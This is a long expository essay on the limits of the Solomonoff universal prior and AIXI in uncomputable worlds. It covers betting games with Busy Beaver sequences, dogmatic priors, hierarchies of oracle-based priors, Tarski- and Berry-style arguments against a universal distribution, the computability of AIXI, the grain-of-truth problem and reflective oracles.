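All these bets lose, because the true length of the next run is BB(2^(n+1)), and for large n describing that number takes far more than 100 extra bits, even given N. By Dai's estimate, the agent assigns a probability below 2^(−100) to a 0 in the one round where it appears, so it takes the safe bet in that round.

The agent loses at most about 1 per block, up to a constant factor, because at most 2^100 lengths can have self-delimiting descriptions of 100 bits or fewer, and each wasted bet forgoes 2^(−100). It earns nearly BB(2^(n+1))/2^100 from its safe bets in the same block.

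Dai concluded that the agent does infinitely worse than the person, because the blocks never end. His estimate does not quite establish this, since it ignores what the agent can learn from earlier blocks. On an endless run of 1s, "the next digit is a 0" is always easy to describe, but M comes to give it almost no probability. M could similarly come to give little probability to "the next run will be twice as long" after that prediction has failed many times. A hypothesis that predicts this only in the nth block has to specify n, which usually takes at least about log₂ n bits. Dai's reasoning therefore guarantees wasted bets only until this overhead reaches 100 bits.

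### A version with shorter blocks

Dai expected people to object that the agent's mistakes became too rare, so he proposed a sequence with shorter runs of 1s. Each run length is the smallest whole number whose shortest description, given all the earlier lengths, takes more than 100 bits. He calculated that a length could exceed the one before it by at most 2^101. With self-delimiting descriptions, the lengths stay below about 2^100, because at most that many numbers have descriptions of 100 bits or fewer.

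But this bound also limits what the safe bet can earn. In a block of at most about 2^100 rounds, betting on 1 throughout earns at most about 1, and betting on 0 throughout earns exactly 1, so Dai's recommended strategy no longer has an advantage over the opposite one.

The definition also does not ensure that the agent misses the 0s. The mixture contains a hypothesis that makes the next 0 equally likely to fall in each of the next 2^100 rounds. Under this hypothesis, the chance of a 0 starts at 2^(−100) and rises as the block goes on without one. If the earlier blocks favour this hypothesis, the agent may keep betting on 0 until it wins.

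We can fix the game by putting each 0 in the first round in which the agent takes the safe bet. Such a round must come, because betting on 0 throughout an endless run of 1s would make the agent's log loss grow without limit, and the hypothesis "only 1s from now on" keeps that loss bounded. The agent then earns 2^(−100) per block, while a player who always bets on 0 earns 1. However, this environment is again adversarial, since it places the 0s according to the agent's choices. Among Dai's examples, the agent loses a negligible share of its reward in the natural one and a larger share only in those with an adversary.

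### The advantage of a lucky player

The critic thought the person's knowledge of the sequence was unfair, so Dai suggested giving AIXI the same advantage through an extra rule. If AIXI saw rapidly growing numbers that no short program explained, it would assign some probability to their being Busy Beaver values. Dai first said that this would surely be an improvement across all uncomputable universes, then withdrew the word "surely". The critic replied that a player with this rule would also mistake other numbers for Busy Beaver values, and would do worse in worlds that merely look similar.

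The complaint has some force, because "always bet on 1" is a trivial program that happens to suit this game. *A math problem I'm trying to figure out now* poses the broader question of whether, in guessing games with one-dollar stakes, one strategy could stay within a constant of every other strategy in its own class of computability. In 2011 a participant in a related discussion cited a proof on the mathematics question-and-answer site MathOverflow that any prior, computable or not, loses to some ordinary human whose beliefs happen to fit the sequence.

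No player can stay within a fixed number of dollars of both "always 0" and "always 1" on every sequence, even with a hypercomputer or random choices. Suppose a player always stays within c dollars of both. The two constant guessers have opposite scores, and after 10,000 tosses of a fair coin the better of them has won about $80 on average. The player must then average at least about 80 − c dollars. But nobody can expect to profit from guessing a fair coin, so c must be at least about 80. The better guesser's average winnings grow like √n, so with enough tosses they exceed any c.

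Losing to some lucky player is therefore not a defect specific to the universal prior. But AIXI can lose more than a randomising player, since its loss can grow in proportion to the number of rounds instead of the square root of that number.

### An agent that never tests the box

The players in all these games see every digit regardless of how they bet, while a customer of the aliens learns what the box does for her by using it. One reader of *Does Solomonoff always win* thought the important question was whether an AI with Solomonoff's prior could exploit a real halting oracle as well as a human could. The guessing games do not test this because the players cannot interact with the world.

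Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a universal prior can stop AIXI from ever trying something. They start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ and any computable policy π, meaning a rule that picks an action after each history. They then define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν gives it a reward of 0 for ever, which they call hell. The new prior is

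ξ′ = ½ ν + (ε/2) ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. It still gives every lower semicomputable environment a positive weight, so it is a legitimate universal prior. They call it a *dogmatic prior*.

Let π be a policy of never asking the aliens' box a question, and let ε be 0.01. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything it sees, so their posterior weights stay at 1/(1 + ε), or about 99 per cent, for ν and about 1 per cent for ξ. Leike and Hutter scale total reward to lie between 0 and 1, so testing the box can be worth at most about 0.0099 to this agent. If the agent expects a total reward of more than 0.01 from leaving the box alone, it will do so.

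The agent could watch scientists ask the box a thousand questions, learn to predict the answers very well, and still expect to be punished for asking a question of its own. This is because ν makes the same predictions as ξ about everything the agent sees without touching the box, so the scientists' success is no evidence against ν.

While the agent follows π, the dogmatic prior ξ′ gives each history (1 + ε)/2 times the probability that ξ gives it. With ε at 0.01, this adds less than one bit to the log loss over the agent's whole life, but the prior could make the agent miss almost all the reward available from the box.

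Leike and Hutter also prove that for any computable policy there is a universal prior under which AIXI earns within ε of what that policy earns in every environment, computable or not, including a world with a real oracle. The problem can also arise in a world that the agent's class contains, so it does not depend on hypercomputation. Moving some of the prior to the oracle would not help an agent that judges testing the box too risky.

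They regard the universal machines behind such priors as unnatural, but know of no successful definition of a natural one. Their theorem shows that some universal priors have this effect, but not that a typical one does, or that AIXI with an ordinary choice of machine would avoid the aliens' box.

### Which reward guarantees remain

The results that connect AIXI's beliefs to its reward mostly assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is in the model class. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of such agents, calls this the only strong assumption in its Bayesian setup. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) makes the same assumption, which it calls a "grain of truth", for agents that also predict their own actions, and its convergence result depends on it.

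| Property | What it says | Position for AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy value convergence | The agent's estimate of what its own policy will earn approaches the true value | Holds if the true environment is in the class |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | The agent acts optimally on average in the long run, in every environment in the class | Fails |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | The agent's actions become optimal in the limit, in every environment in the class | Impossible for any agent |
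| Pareto optimality | No policy does at least as well everywhere in the class and better somewhere | Holds, but every other policy has it too |
| Maximal Legg–Hutter intelligence | No policy has a higher expected reward under ξ | Holds only for the universal machine that defines ξ |

On-policy convergence is the most useful of these for a customer, but it covers only the policy the agent follows. An agent that never tests the box can have a perfectly accurate estimate of the value of going without it.

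Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) reports that Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010 by proving that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior has this property in the class of all computable environments. The difficulty is that an agent that values early rewards may stop exploring too soon.

Lattimore's agent BayesExp, which adds deliberate exploration to AIXI, achieves weak asymptotic optimality. But the guarantee covers only environments in the agent's class, and Leike and Hutter note that the agent must sometimes explore in ways it expects to be very harmful or dangerous.

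The last two properties in the table require no assumption about which environment is real, so they still hold in an uncomputable world. But we can't infer from them how much reward the agent will get there, because Pareto optimality compares policies across the environments in the class and Legg–Hutter intelligence averages over those environments, which don't include the true oracle.

### When the agent would still buy the box

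Losing a guarantee does not mean that the agent will do badly. AIXI will buy the box if computable hypotheses with enough weight predict that it pays. Suppose the box costs 10, each right answer earns 1 and each wrong answer costs 1. The agent has 1,000 questions about programs of up to 30 bits. If it gives each answer a probability p of being right, its expected profit is

1000 · (2p − 1) − 10,

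which is positive when p is above 0.505. After enough successful tests, the Ω table and similar hypotheses outweigh luck, p is close to 1, and the agent expects a profit of nearly 990. It buys the box while giving zero probability to the box being an oracle.

AIXI and a person who believes the box is an oracle could still disagree about programs much longer than any they have tested. A table of answers for programs of up to 30 bits does no better than a coin toss on a program of 1,000 bits. Suppose the aliens charge 1 for a single answer about a hard program of that length, and a right answer is worth 1.5. If AIXI gives the box even odds of being right, it values the answer at 0.75 and declines. A person who is 90 per cent sure that the box is an oracle values the answer at 1.35 or more and buys it. If the box is an oracle, AIXI has missed a profit of 0.5.

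The agent could do better if many such questions were on sale. Its expectimax calculation accounts for what it would learn from early purchases, so it might buy a few answers as a trial and continue if they proved right. It is most likely to lose out when it faces one large, irreversible decision and has no test results for programs of similar length. The person has no such results either, so her 90 per cent has to come from something else, such as a theory of how the box works.

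## Why a larger prior leaves out something else

AIXI rejects the answer about the 1,000-bit program because its prior has no term for a true oracle. A designer could fix this by assigning the oracle a millionth of the prior, but that would cover only that one device. Dai and others looked for a general rule that would also cover uncomputable worlds nobody has imagined yet. Their proposals cover the aliens' box, but each leaves out some other device that people can describe.

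### Machines with a halting oracle

The simplest proposal keeps Solomonoff's construction, in which coin flips supply the program, but runs the program on a universal machine that can consult a halting oracle at any step. The resulting prior, M₁, gives weight to every law that such a machine can approximate from below. The law of the aliens' box is one of them, because a short program can pass each question to the oracle and copy the answer.

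Dai rejected this idea in his 2005 message because the same problem returns one level up. Turing's proof still works if every machine in the numbered list can consult a halting oracle, so no machine of this kind can always tell whether the others halt. A *second-level oracle*, which answers halting questions about programs that use the first oracle, therefore has no term in M₁.

M₁ is also harder to approximate than M. An ordinary program can approach M from below, but only a program with a halting oracle can do the same for M₁.

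### Machines that revise their output

Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), found a way to include the oracle's answers without putting an oracle inside the machine. He published the work in a journal in 2002 as *Hierarchies of generalized Kolmogorov complexities and nonenumerable universal measures*. His machines can change symbols they have already printed, which Solomonoff's machine cannot do. To produce h, the record of which programs halt, a machine prints a 0 for every program, simulates them all, and changes the nth digit to 1 if the nth program halts. Each digit changes at most once, so every finite stretch of the record eventually becomes correct, though nobody watching can tell when. Schmidhuber imagined a universe with simple laws in which the apparently random noise follows this record.

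A sequence is *limit computable* if a program's guesses at each digit eventually settle on the right value, with no signal that they have settled. These are exactly the sequences that a machine with a halting oracle can compute. The machine can use the oracle to check whether a guess will ever change again, since a search for the next change either halts or runs for ever. Conversely, an ordinary program can imitate the oracle by running each program and answering "never halts" until it halts. Each digit depends on finitely many of the oracle's answers, so it settles once those are right. Chernov and Schmidhuber point out that the shortest descriptions on the two kinds of machine may differ in length, so the two approaches can weight the same sequences differently.

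Schmidhuber's first new prior uses machines that may revise their output only if the new version comes later in alphabetical order. Changing a 0 to a 1 meets this condition, so the prior gives h a probability that stays above a fixed positive value however long the record grows. It does the same for the digits of Ω. The prior dominates M and is still limit computable.

If the aliens' box prints 0 for "halts" and 1 for "never halts", its record s is h with every digit swapped. The alphabetical rule then makes the new prior's probability for s shrink to zero.

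To see why, let C(x) be the prior's total probability for everything from the string x onwards in alphabetical order. A program can approximate C(x) from below. If s had a positive probability of its own, C would drop by that amount just after s, and we could choose a fraction q inside the drop. A program could then list the strings for which C(x) exceeds q, which are those that come no later than s. Read as binary fractions, these strings would give computable lower bounds that converge to s. The fraction for h also has computable lower bounds that converge to it, and the two fractions add up to one, so a program could compute h.

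Schmidhuber's most general machines can change any digit in either direction. The prior built from them gives weight to every limit-computable sequence, including both versions of the record, but some of their programs keep changing a digit forever. No limit-computable method can identify those programs. If one could, a program could run the method on itself and do the opposite of what it guessed. The program would keep flipping a digit while the current guess was "settles" and leave the digit alone while the guess was "never settles", so the method's final guess would be wrong. This prior therefore leaves out the record of which programs settle, and Schmidhuber shows that the prior itself is not limit computable.

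Hutter's *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* compares seven classes of probability laws and proves a more general limit, that no limit-computable prior dominates all the limit-computable laws. A machine with a halting oracle can defeat any limit-computable prior Q by choosing each digit against Q's predictions, just as a program defeats a computable predictor. The resulting sequence is limit computable, and the probability Q assigns to it falls by roughly half or more with each digit. A designer can give half the weight to this sequence and half to Q, and the mixture will still be limit computable. But the same construction then produces a new sequence that defeats the mixture, so there is no largest class that a limit-computable prior can dominate.

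### A level for every countable ordinal

The designer can also keep adding oracle levels. A machine with a second-level oracle gives a prior M₂, which omits a third-level oracle, and so on. A single mixture can cover all of these priors, with half the weight on M, a quarter on M₁, an eighth on M₂ and so on. This mixture omits a device that takes a level number and a program and outputs whether the program halts when it can use the oracle of that level. Every hypothesis in the mixture belongs to some finite level k. If one of them described this device, a machine at level k could solve the halting problem for machines at level k, which Turing's argument shows is impossible.

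Mathematicians number the levels beyond the finite ones with *ordinals*, which continue counting past the whole numbers. The first infinite ordinal is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω + ω. An ordinal is countable if someone could list all the ordinals below it as a first item, a second item and so on. There are uncountably many countable ordinals, but a probability distribution can give positive weight to only countably many hypotheses, so no single distribution can give positive weight to a level for every countable ordinal.

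Choosing the levels well does not avoid this either. Any countable collection of countable ordinals has a countable ordinal above all of them, so the designer can always describe a higher level. Far enough up, no program can list the levels below in order, so the designer has to supply the ordering as extra uncomputable information.

### Dai's prior over set-theoretic descriptions

Dai had earlier proposed a set-theoretic universal measure that skips the hierarchy of machines. It defines an object's complexity as the length of its shortest description in the language of set theory, the usual foundation for mathematics. If the language has n symbols, a description of length l adds n^(−l) to the object's weight. With 20 symbols, a description 50 symbols long adds about 10^(−65). The total stays finite if no description is the beginning of another. Set theory can define the halting oracle, the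 second-level oracle and far stronger devices in a few lines, so they all receive positive weight.

By 2005 Dai had found that this prior also omits a device that decides whether any given statement of set theory is true. The omission follows from Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define truth for its own sentences. Suppose it could, with a formula True that holds of exactly the true sentences. We could then construct a sentence L equivalent to "True does not hold of L". L would be true exactly when it is not true, which is a contradiction. The formula therefore cannot exist, and the language cannot describe the device.

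The new prior is also much harder to determine than the earlier ones, because some of its weights depend on questions that the accepted axioms leave open. A reader of *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Dai's 2012 list, asked about the description "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, otherwise 1". The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers, and the standard axioms neither prove nor refute it. Dai replied that the description adds to the weight of 0 if the hypothesis is true and to the weight of 1 if it is false, even if nobody can find out which. He compared this with P = NP, which might also be impossible to settle, although an agent still has to decide whether to look for a fast algorithm.

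| Prior | What it adds | A device or record it omits | How to approximate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal prior M | Every computable law | Halting oracle | From below, by a program |
| Schmidhuber's alphabetical prior | The record h and the digits of Ω | h with its digits swapped | By a program whose guesses settle |
| M₁, from machines with a halting oracle | Every limit-computable sequence | Second-level oracle | From below, with a halting oracle |
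| Mixture of all finite levels | Oracles of every finite level | One device covering all those levels | No oracle of a finite level is enough |
| Dai's set-theoretic prior | Everything set theory can define | Device that decides set-theoretic truth | No method definable in set theory |

### Whether the truth device is conceivable

In 2012 Dai stated the Tarski argument for second-order logic, which can make claims about all collections of objects as well as the objects. An agent whose prior covers everything this logic can describe gives zero probability to an alien's claim to own a device that tells which sentences of the logic are true.

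Yudkowsky replied that the agent should find the device inconceivable. He took the device to report truths about the universe, including itself. We could then ask it, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" If it answers "no", the right answer was "yes", and vice versa. No consistent world contains a device that always gets such questions right, so its correct probability is zero.

Dai answered that his device reports truths of a particular logic, not truths about the universe. That logic cannot describe the device, so describing a universe that contains the device requires a richer language. The device therefore deals with something simpler than the universe it is in. Dai saw no reason why an agent could not conceive of such a universe.

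The halting oracle supports Dai on this point. A box that gave correct yes-or-no answers about programs that consult it would also be impossible, because a program could query the box about itself and then do the opposite of what the box predicted. (Reflective oracles, which handle machines that consult them, answer some questions at random.) The aliens claim only that their box works for ordinary programs, and that claim is consistent.

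Yudkowsky then tried to describe Dai's device within the logic. He took a finite set of axioms for set theory and imagined a device that prints "true" for any sentence that holds in every set, when each set is treated as a miniature universe. Dai offered the sentence "these axioms are false" as a counterexample. Dai assumed that the axioms hold only in the universe of all sets, which is too large to be a set. The sentence is then true in every set, so Yudkowsky's device prints "true", while Dai's prints "false".

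Yudkowsky objected that some universes of set theory contain sets that satisfy the same axioms, so the answer depends on which universe the device is about. Both men said the subject was beyond their expertise. The objection is a reason to doubt that "the truths of set theory" describes just one device. But once someone specifies a universe, Tarski's theorem applies to its truths, and the device for those truths is still missing from the prior.

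### The Berry paradox

Dai's other argument does not depend on any particular language. It adapts Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest whole number that nobody can define in fewer than twenty words". That phrase has fewer than twenty words, so it seems to define the number after all.

The argument depends on very large numbers with short names, so Dai used Donald Knuth's up-arrow notation. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows build a tower of exponents, so 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3^^^2 is 3^^3, and 3^^^3 is a tower of 3^^^2 threes. In general, 3^^^1 is 3, and 3^^^(n+1) is a tower of 3^^^n threes.

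In 2009 Dai asked readers to take any probability distribution P over the whole numbers and consider the smallest number x with P(x) below 1/3^^^3. Such a number exists because at most 3^^^3 numbers can have a probability of 1/3^^^3 or more. The description of x is short, so a prior that favours short descriptions should give x a much higher probability than P does. Therefore, no choice of P is the universal distribution we were looking for.

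A reader of the 2012 version objected that Solomonoff's theory would not count the phrase as a description, because no one can use it to compute x. Dai replied that uncomputable physics might let someone build a device that finds x and shows it to us.

A number as improbable as 1/3^^^3 would be too long to write down in our universe, but the same problem arises with shorter ones. There are 2^1001 strings of 1,001 bits, and their probabilities under M add up to at most one, so some string of at most that length has a probability below 2^(−1000). A person might assign a probability of one in a thousand to the aliens sending the first such string. If they do, she loses about 10 bits when scored on that probability, while M loses more than 1,000.

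Another reader pointed out that the description of x includes a description of P, so it is not short if P is complicated. Demski had already asked in 2009 whether the argument needs description lengths at all, and Dai answered with a version that uses only dominance. For each n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, let x_n be the first object to which P gives a probability below 1/3^^^n. In a slightly simplified form, the rival distribution is

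P′(x) = ½ · P(x) + Σ 3^(−n), summed over every n for which x = x_n.

The extra weights 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on add up to one half, so the probabilities in P′ add up to one if those in P do.

Suppose P dominates P′. Then there is a fixed w above zero such that P(x) ≥ w · P′(x) for every x. At x_n, this gives

w · 3^(−n) ≤ P(x_n) < 1/3^^^n, and therefore w < 3^n / 3^^^n.

For n = 1 the bound on w is 1. For n = 2 it is 9 divided by 7.6 trillion, or about 1.2 × 10^(−12), and for n = 3 it is 27 divided by a tower of 7.6 trillion threes. The bounds approach zero, so no positive w satisfies them all, and P does not dominate P′.

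The old prior fails even when the gap is much smaller than the one the up-arrows produce. Hutter uses the same kind of rival in another proof that no computable prior dominates every computable one. He divides the whole numbers into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In the nth block, the rival gives a probability of 1/(n(n + 1)) to the number that is least likely under the old prior. The old prior gave that number at most 1/2^(n−1), so by the 21st block the rival gives it over 2,000 times as much. A program that can calculate the old prior exactly can also calculate the rival. M has no such rival within its own class, because finding the least likely number in a block requires upper bounds on M, and a program can compute only lower bounds.

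Demski suspected that the paradox becomes ill-defined if P is meant to cover every level of language at once. Dai replied that for any particular well-defined P, the object x is also well-defined. In Tarski's hierarchy, where each language can define truth for the one below, P′ needs a language at most one level above that of P. Demski accepted that this makes it easy to reject any specific candidate for a universal distribution. He expected that a satisfactory solution to the older paradoxes of truth would also apply to this one, but he did not know of such a solution.

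### Putnam's argument against a universal learning rule

The philosopher Hilary Putnam used diagonalisation against a universal learning rule in 1963, before Solomonoff published his prior. He was criticising the inductive logic of Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formula for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Putnam considered two demands on such a formula. It should learn every computable pattern, so that it eventually gives each correct next digit a probability above one half, and a program should be able to calculate its predictions.

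No formula meets both demands. Start with any string and add 0s until the formula gives another 0 a probability above one half. This must happen eventually, because a string followed by endless 0s is a computable pattern. Then add a 1, which had a probability below one half, and repeat. If a program can calculate the formula's predictions, a program can also print the whole sequence, yet the formula predicts the wrong digit infinitely often.

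In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) treats the universal prior M as an attempt to escape this conflict by weakening the second demand. M learns every computable sequence, and a program can at least approximate it from below. Sterkenburg concludes that a generalised form of Putnam's argument defeats this attempt.

M predicts the next digit with a ratio, M(x0)/M(x), and lower bounds on both parts of a ratio do not give lower bounds on the ratio. Putnam's construction requires only confirming that a probability has passed one half, and rising lower bounds are enough for that. The construction therefore defeats any formula whose predictions a program can approach from below. M learns every computable sequence, so its predictions cannot be approached from below and are only limit computable.

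If we accept limit-computable predictions, we could require the formula to learn every limit-computable pattern. Putnam's construction, carried out with a halting oracle, then produces a limit-computable sequence on which the formula keeps failing. Sterkenburg infers that there is no universal learning method, Bayesian or otherwise. He compares this with the "no free lunch" results in machine learning, according to which no method succeeds on every problem without assumptions. He adds that those results depend on how we define a problem and success, and that a weak enough definition may allow such a method.

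### Approximations that disagree for ever

The philosopher Sven Neth has used Putnam's argument to pose a dilemma for defenders of the universal prior, who usually face two objections. The first is that the prior depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine. Defenders reply that the choice stops mattering as data accumulate, because any two versions of M dominate each other and so, by a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, their predictions converge with probability one. The second objection is that M is not computable. Defenders reply that a real system can use a computable approximation.

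Neth argues that these replies conflict. Let p be a computable approximation whose probabilities add up properly, and let D be a computable sequence that goes against p's prediction at every digit. The first n digits of D have a probability of at most 2^(−n) under p, so p gives the whole sequence a probability of zero. Now let p′ be a second computable approximation that puts half its weight on D and half on p. If the data follow D for 20 digits, p′ gives a probability of at least 99.9999 per cent to the claim that they will always follow D, while p still gives that claim a probability of zero, and the gap grows as more digits of D arrive.

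A system that used p would therefore treat D as AIXI treats the true oracle, even though an ordinary program generates D. Defenders could require all acceptable approximations to assign probability zero to the same sequences, but this would rule out some computable sequences in advance, and M was supposed to be able to learn all of them.

They could also claim that M represents the agent's real beliefs, and that the agent uses approximations only to report them. Neth accepts that this would avoid the problem, but he doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior. If he is right, the guarantee that M can learn any computable pattern does not apply to a machine that anyone could build.

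### The case for stopping at computability

Every prior omits something, so the fact that M omits halting oracles is not by itself a reason to prefer another prior. The same objection applies to M₁, which omits second-level oracles. A defender of M can add that computability is a natural place to stop, because the standard models of computation all define the same computable functions, the Church–Turing thesis equates these with what a person can work out by following rules, and no known physical process can compute more.

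One reader of the 2012 list suggested that if somebody built a stronger device, we should redefine "computable" to include whatever it produces. People could do that, but the definition would then depend on what physics allows, and an agent with a fixed prior could not revise it.

Of the seven classes Hutter compares, M's class, the lower semicomputable semimeasures, is the largest that a limit-computable prior can dominate. But he also notes that this choice is not unique, since Schmidhuber's alphabetical prior covers more. *The New AI* recommends that prior over Solomonoff's to anyone who wants a limit-computable one, because it covers more and is no less computable in this sense.

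In 2009, Demski raised a related doubt about whether M is the best we can do. A program can approximate M, whereas Schmidhuber's most general prior is not limit computable. But Demski argued that a theorem prover could partly approximate this stronger prior by proving that particular programs settle, and he asked whether this really differs from approximating M.

Schmidhuber expected the larger priors to interest philosophers more than pragmatists. He noted that a universe whose apparent noise followed an uncomputable rule might be impossible to distinguish from a random one. He preferred a prior that favours worlds a computer can generate quickly, and on that basis predicted that radioactive decay follows a short, fast algorithm that nobody has noticed yet.

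His concern about detection is stronger for noise than for the aliens' box. A customer can decide which programs to submit to the box and can confirm many of its answers, but nobody can choose which digit of the noise to examine.

The diagonal arguments prove that every prior leaves something out, but it need not be the aliens' box. If the box answers questions about programs in a fixed order, a prior with half its weight on M and half on the correct record is limit computable, as M's own predictions are, so including this hypothesis does not raise the prior's level of uncomputability. A designer could also reserve some probability for hypotheses nobody has stated, although it is not obvious how evidence should change that share.

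## Worlds that contain an agent like AIXI

A world that contains a second AIXI falls outside AIXI's model class, because no program can compute AIXI's choices. Two AIXI agents that meet therefore cannot model each other exactly, just as neither could model the alien black box, even if their world contains no other oracle.

Leike and Hutter prove by contradiction that AIXI is uncomputable. If a program could compute AIXI's policy, an environment could run that program and give a reward of 0 for as long as the agent follows the policy, and a reward of 1 in every cycle after the agent first departs from it. This environment would belong to the class with some weight w above zero. AIXI would receive only zeros there, so its estimate of what its own policy will earn would approach zero. But the environment would have predicted every percept with certainty, so its weight would still be at least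 w, and departing from the policy would be worth at least w. Once the estimate fell below w, AIXI would prefer to depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

Suppose that our agent controls everything a second AIXI sees, including its rewards, and watches what it does. If this world were in the class, the argument that excluded the halting oracle would apply again. A program could find each of the second agent's actions by waiting for a lower bound to pass one half, which would make AIXI's policy computable. It is not computable, so the class does not contain this world. However, a short program can replace a second AIXI that behaves simply, such as one that sits in a closed room and pulls the same lever forever.

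### How far AIXI is from being computable

The arithmetical hierarchy sorts problems by the oracle a machine needs to solve them. An ordinary program can solve the problems at the bottom. Limit-computable problems are one level up and need a halting oracle. Problems above those need a second-level oracle, a third-level one and so on. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should be at worst limit computable, because an ordinary program cannot approximate anything higher.

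They placed the universal prior and several versions of AIXI in this hierarchy. The results for the prior come from Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015). In the table, "near-optimal" means always within some fixed ε of the best expected reward.

| Quantity or policy | What is enough to calculate or approach it |
|---|---|
| M's probability for a string | A program, from below |
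| M's probability for the next digit | A halting oracle |
| M without the programs that stop printing | A second-level oracle |
| Near-optimal AIXI, finite lifetime | A halting oracle |
| AIXI, finite lifetime | A second-level oracle |
| Near-optimal AIXI, infinite lifetime, original definition | A second-level oracle |
| AIXI, infinite lifetime, original definition | A third-level oracle |
| Near-optimal AIXI, infinite lifetime, revised definition | A halting oracle |
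| AIXI, infinite lifetime, revised definition | A second-level oracle |

Requiring exact optimality adds a level because actions can tie. Good enough approximations will eventually show which of two actions has the higher expected reward if the rewards differ, but if both are worth exactly 0.7, no amount of extra precision confirms that they are equal. An agent that accepts any action within ε of the best can stop calculating once its approximations are close enough.

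The original definition of value for an infinite lifetime adds another level of incomputability. Some environments in the class may stop producing percepts, and this definition counts rewards only in histories that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, after which the world ends, and the other gives 0.01, after which the world continues without further reward. Under the original definition, the first action has a value of zero, so the agent picks the second. Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts every reward the agent receives, so the agent picks the first.

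*On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2018) states that AIXI is not limit computable but has near-optimal versions that are. Leike and Hutter's 2015 proof that AIXI is not limit computable covers the original infinite-lifetime definition, with a suitably chosen universal machine. Much of the difficulty comes from learning, since an ordinary program can act near-optimally for an agent that already knows its world follows a particular computable probability law.

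One construction turns AIXI into a halting oracle. An environment ν copies the universal mixture ξ until it shows the agent a code for some program, with one reward left to collect. Action A then gives a reward of 1/2. Action B gives 1 if the program halts and nothing otherwise, because ν runs the program and waits for it to halt. The prior gives ν four times the weight of ξ, and the odds stay at four to one because the two have agreed so far. If the program halts, the expected reward is at least 0.8 for B and at most 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 for A. If it never halts, the expected reward is at least 0.4 for A and at most 0.2 for B. The agent therefore picks B exactly when the program halts, so anyone who could watch it choose could tell whether the program halts. Yet the agent gives zero probability to a box that answers the same halting questions.

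### Two players without a grain of truth

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeatedly play a known game forever and learn about each other by Bayesian updating. A player has a *grain of truth* if its prior gives positive probability to the strategy its opponent actually uses. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if every player has a grain of truth and plays optimally given its beliefs, their play approaches an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy.

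Two AIXIs do not meet this condition in general. The first agent's environment consists of the game and the second agent's policy. That policy is optimal for a mixture over all lower semicomputable environments, so it is too complex to appear in any of them. The second agent is in the same position. Each can still predict the other about as well as any computable predictor could, but we can no longer use Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to determine where their play will lead.

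Letting both players also consider hypotheses computable with a halting oracle does not help. The same trick environment works against the larger class, so the optimal policy for that class still lies outside it. The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a large class of policies that contains its own optimal policies.

Small classes with this property are easy to find. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each policy in the class cooperates until a set round or until the opponent defects, then always defects. A player who is unsure which of these policies the opponent follows does best with a policy from the same class. If we add tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the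 best reply is no longer in the class.

The game of matching pennies shows why a solution has to involve chance. Each player shows one side of a coin, and the first player wins if the sides match, the second if they differ. If both players were deterministic and could predict each other perfectly, both would always win, which is impossible.

### Oracles that answer questions about their own users

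Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced *reflective oracles* in 2015. Each query is about whether a machine T, which can toss coins, outputs 1 on an input x with probability greater than a fraction p. T may consult the oracle, so some queries concern the oracle's own answers.

The oracle must answer "yes" if T outputs 1 with probability above p, and "no" if T outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p. Otherwise it may give either answer or choose at random. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs for ever. The oracle must answer "yes" for every p below 0.5 and "no" for every p above 0.7. Between these values it is free to choose, and its choices in effect divide the remaining probability of 0.2 between the two outputs.

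A machine could query the oracle about whether the machine itself will output 1 with probability above one half, and then do the opposite of the oracle's answer. If the oracle answers "yes" with probability q, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were below one half, the machine would output 1 with probability above one half, so the rules would require the oracle always to answer "yes", which contradicts q being below one half. If q were above one half, the rules would require it always to answer "no", which is also a contradiction. Only q = 1/2 is consistent, because the machine then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the rules let the oracle randomise.

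The first proof that such an oracle exists did not show how to find one, but Leike and colleagues give a search that an ordinary program can run. The search numbers all the queries and assigns rough answer probabilities to the first k of them. It then runs the machines in those queries for k steps, checks the answers against the rules, and backtracks if any rule fails. There are only finitely many assignments to try at each stage, so the guesses for each query eventually converge, which makes the resulting oracle limit computable.

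The new model class contains every environment that a probabilistic Turing machine can run with access to one fixed reflective oracle. The oracle assigns the missing probability wherever a machine might not halt. The class includes every computable probability law, a Bayesian mixture over the whole class, and a policy that is optimal for that mixture.

The policy gets round the problem of ties. To choose between actions A and B, whose expected rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent considers a machine that outputs 1 with probability

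½ · (value of A − value of B + 1),

and asks the oracle whether this exceeds one half. If A is worth 0.8 and B is worth 0.6, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle says "yes" and the agent takes A. If the two are worth the same, the probability is exactly one half and the oracle may answer at random, but either action is then optimal. The agent never has to find out whether there was a tie.

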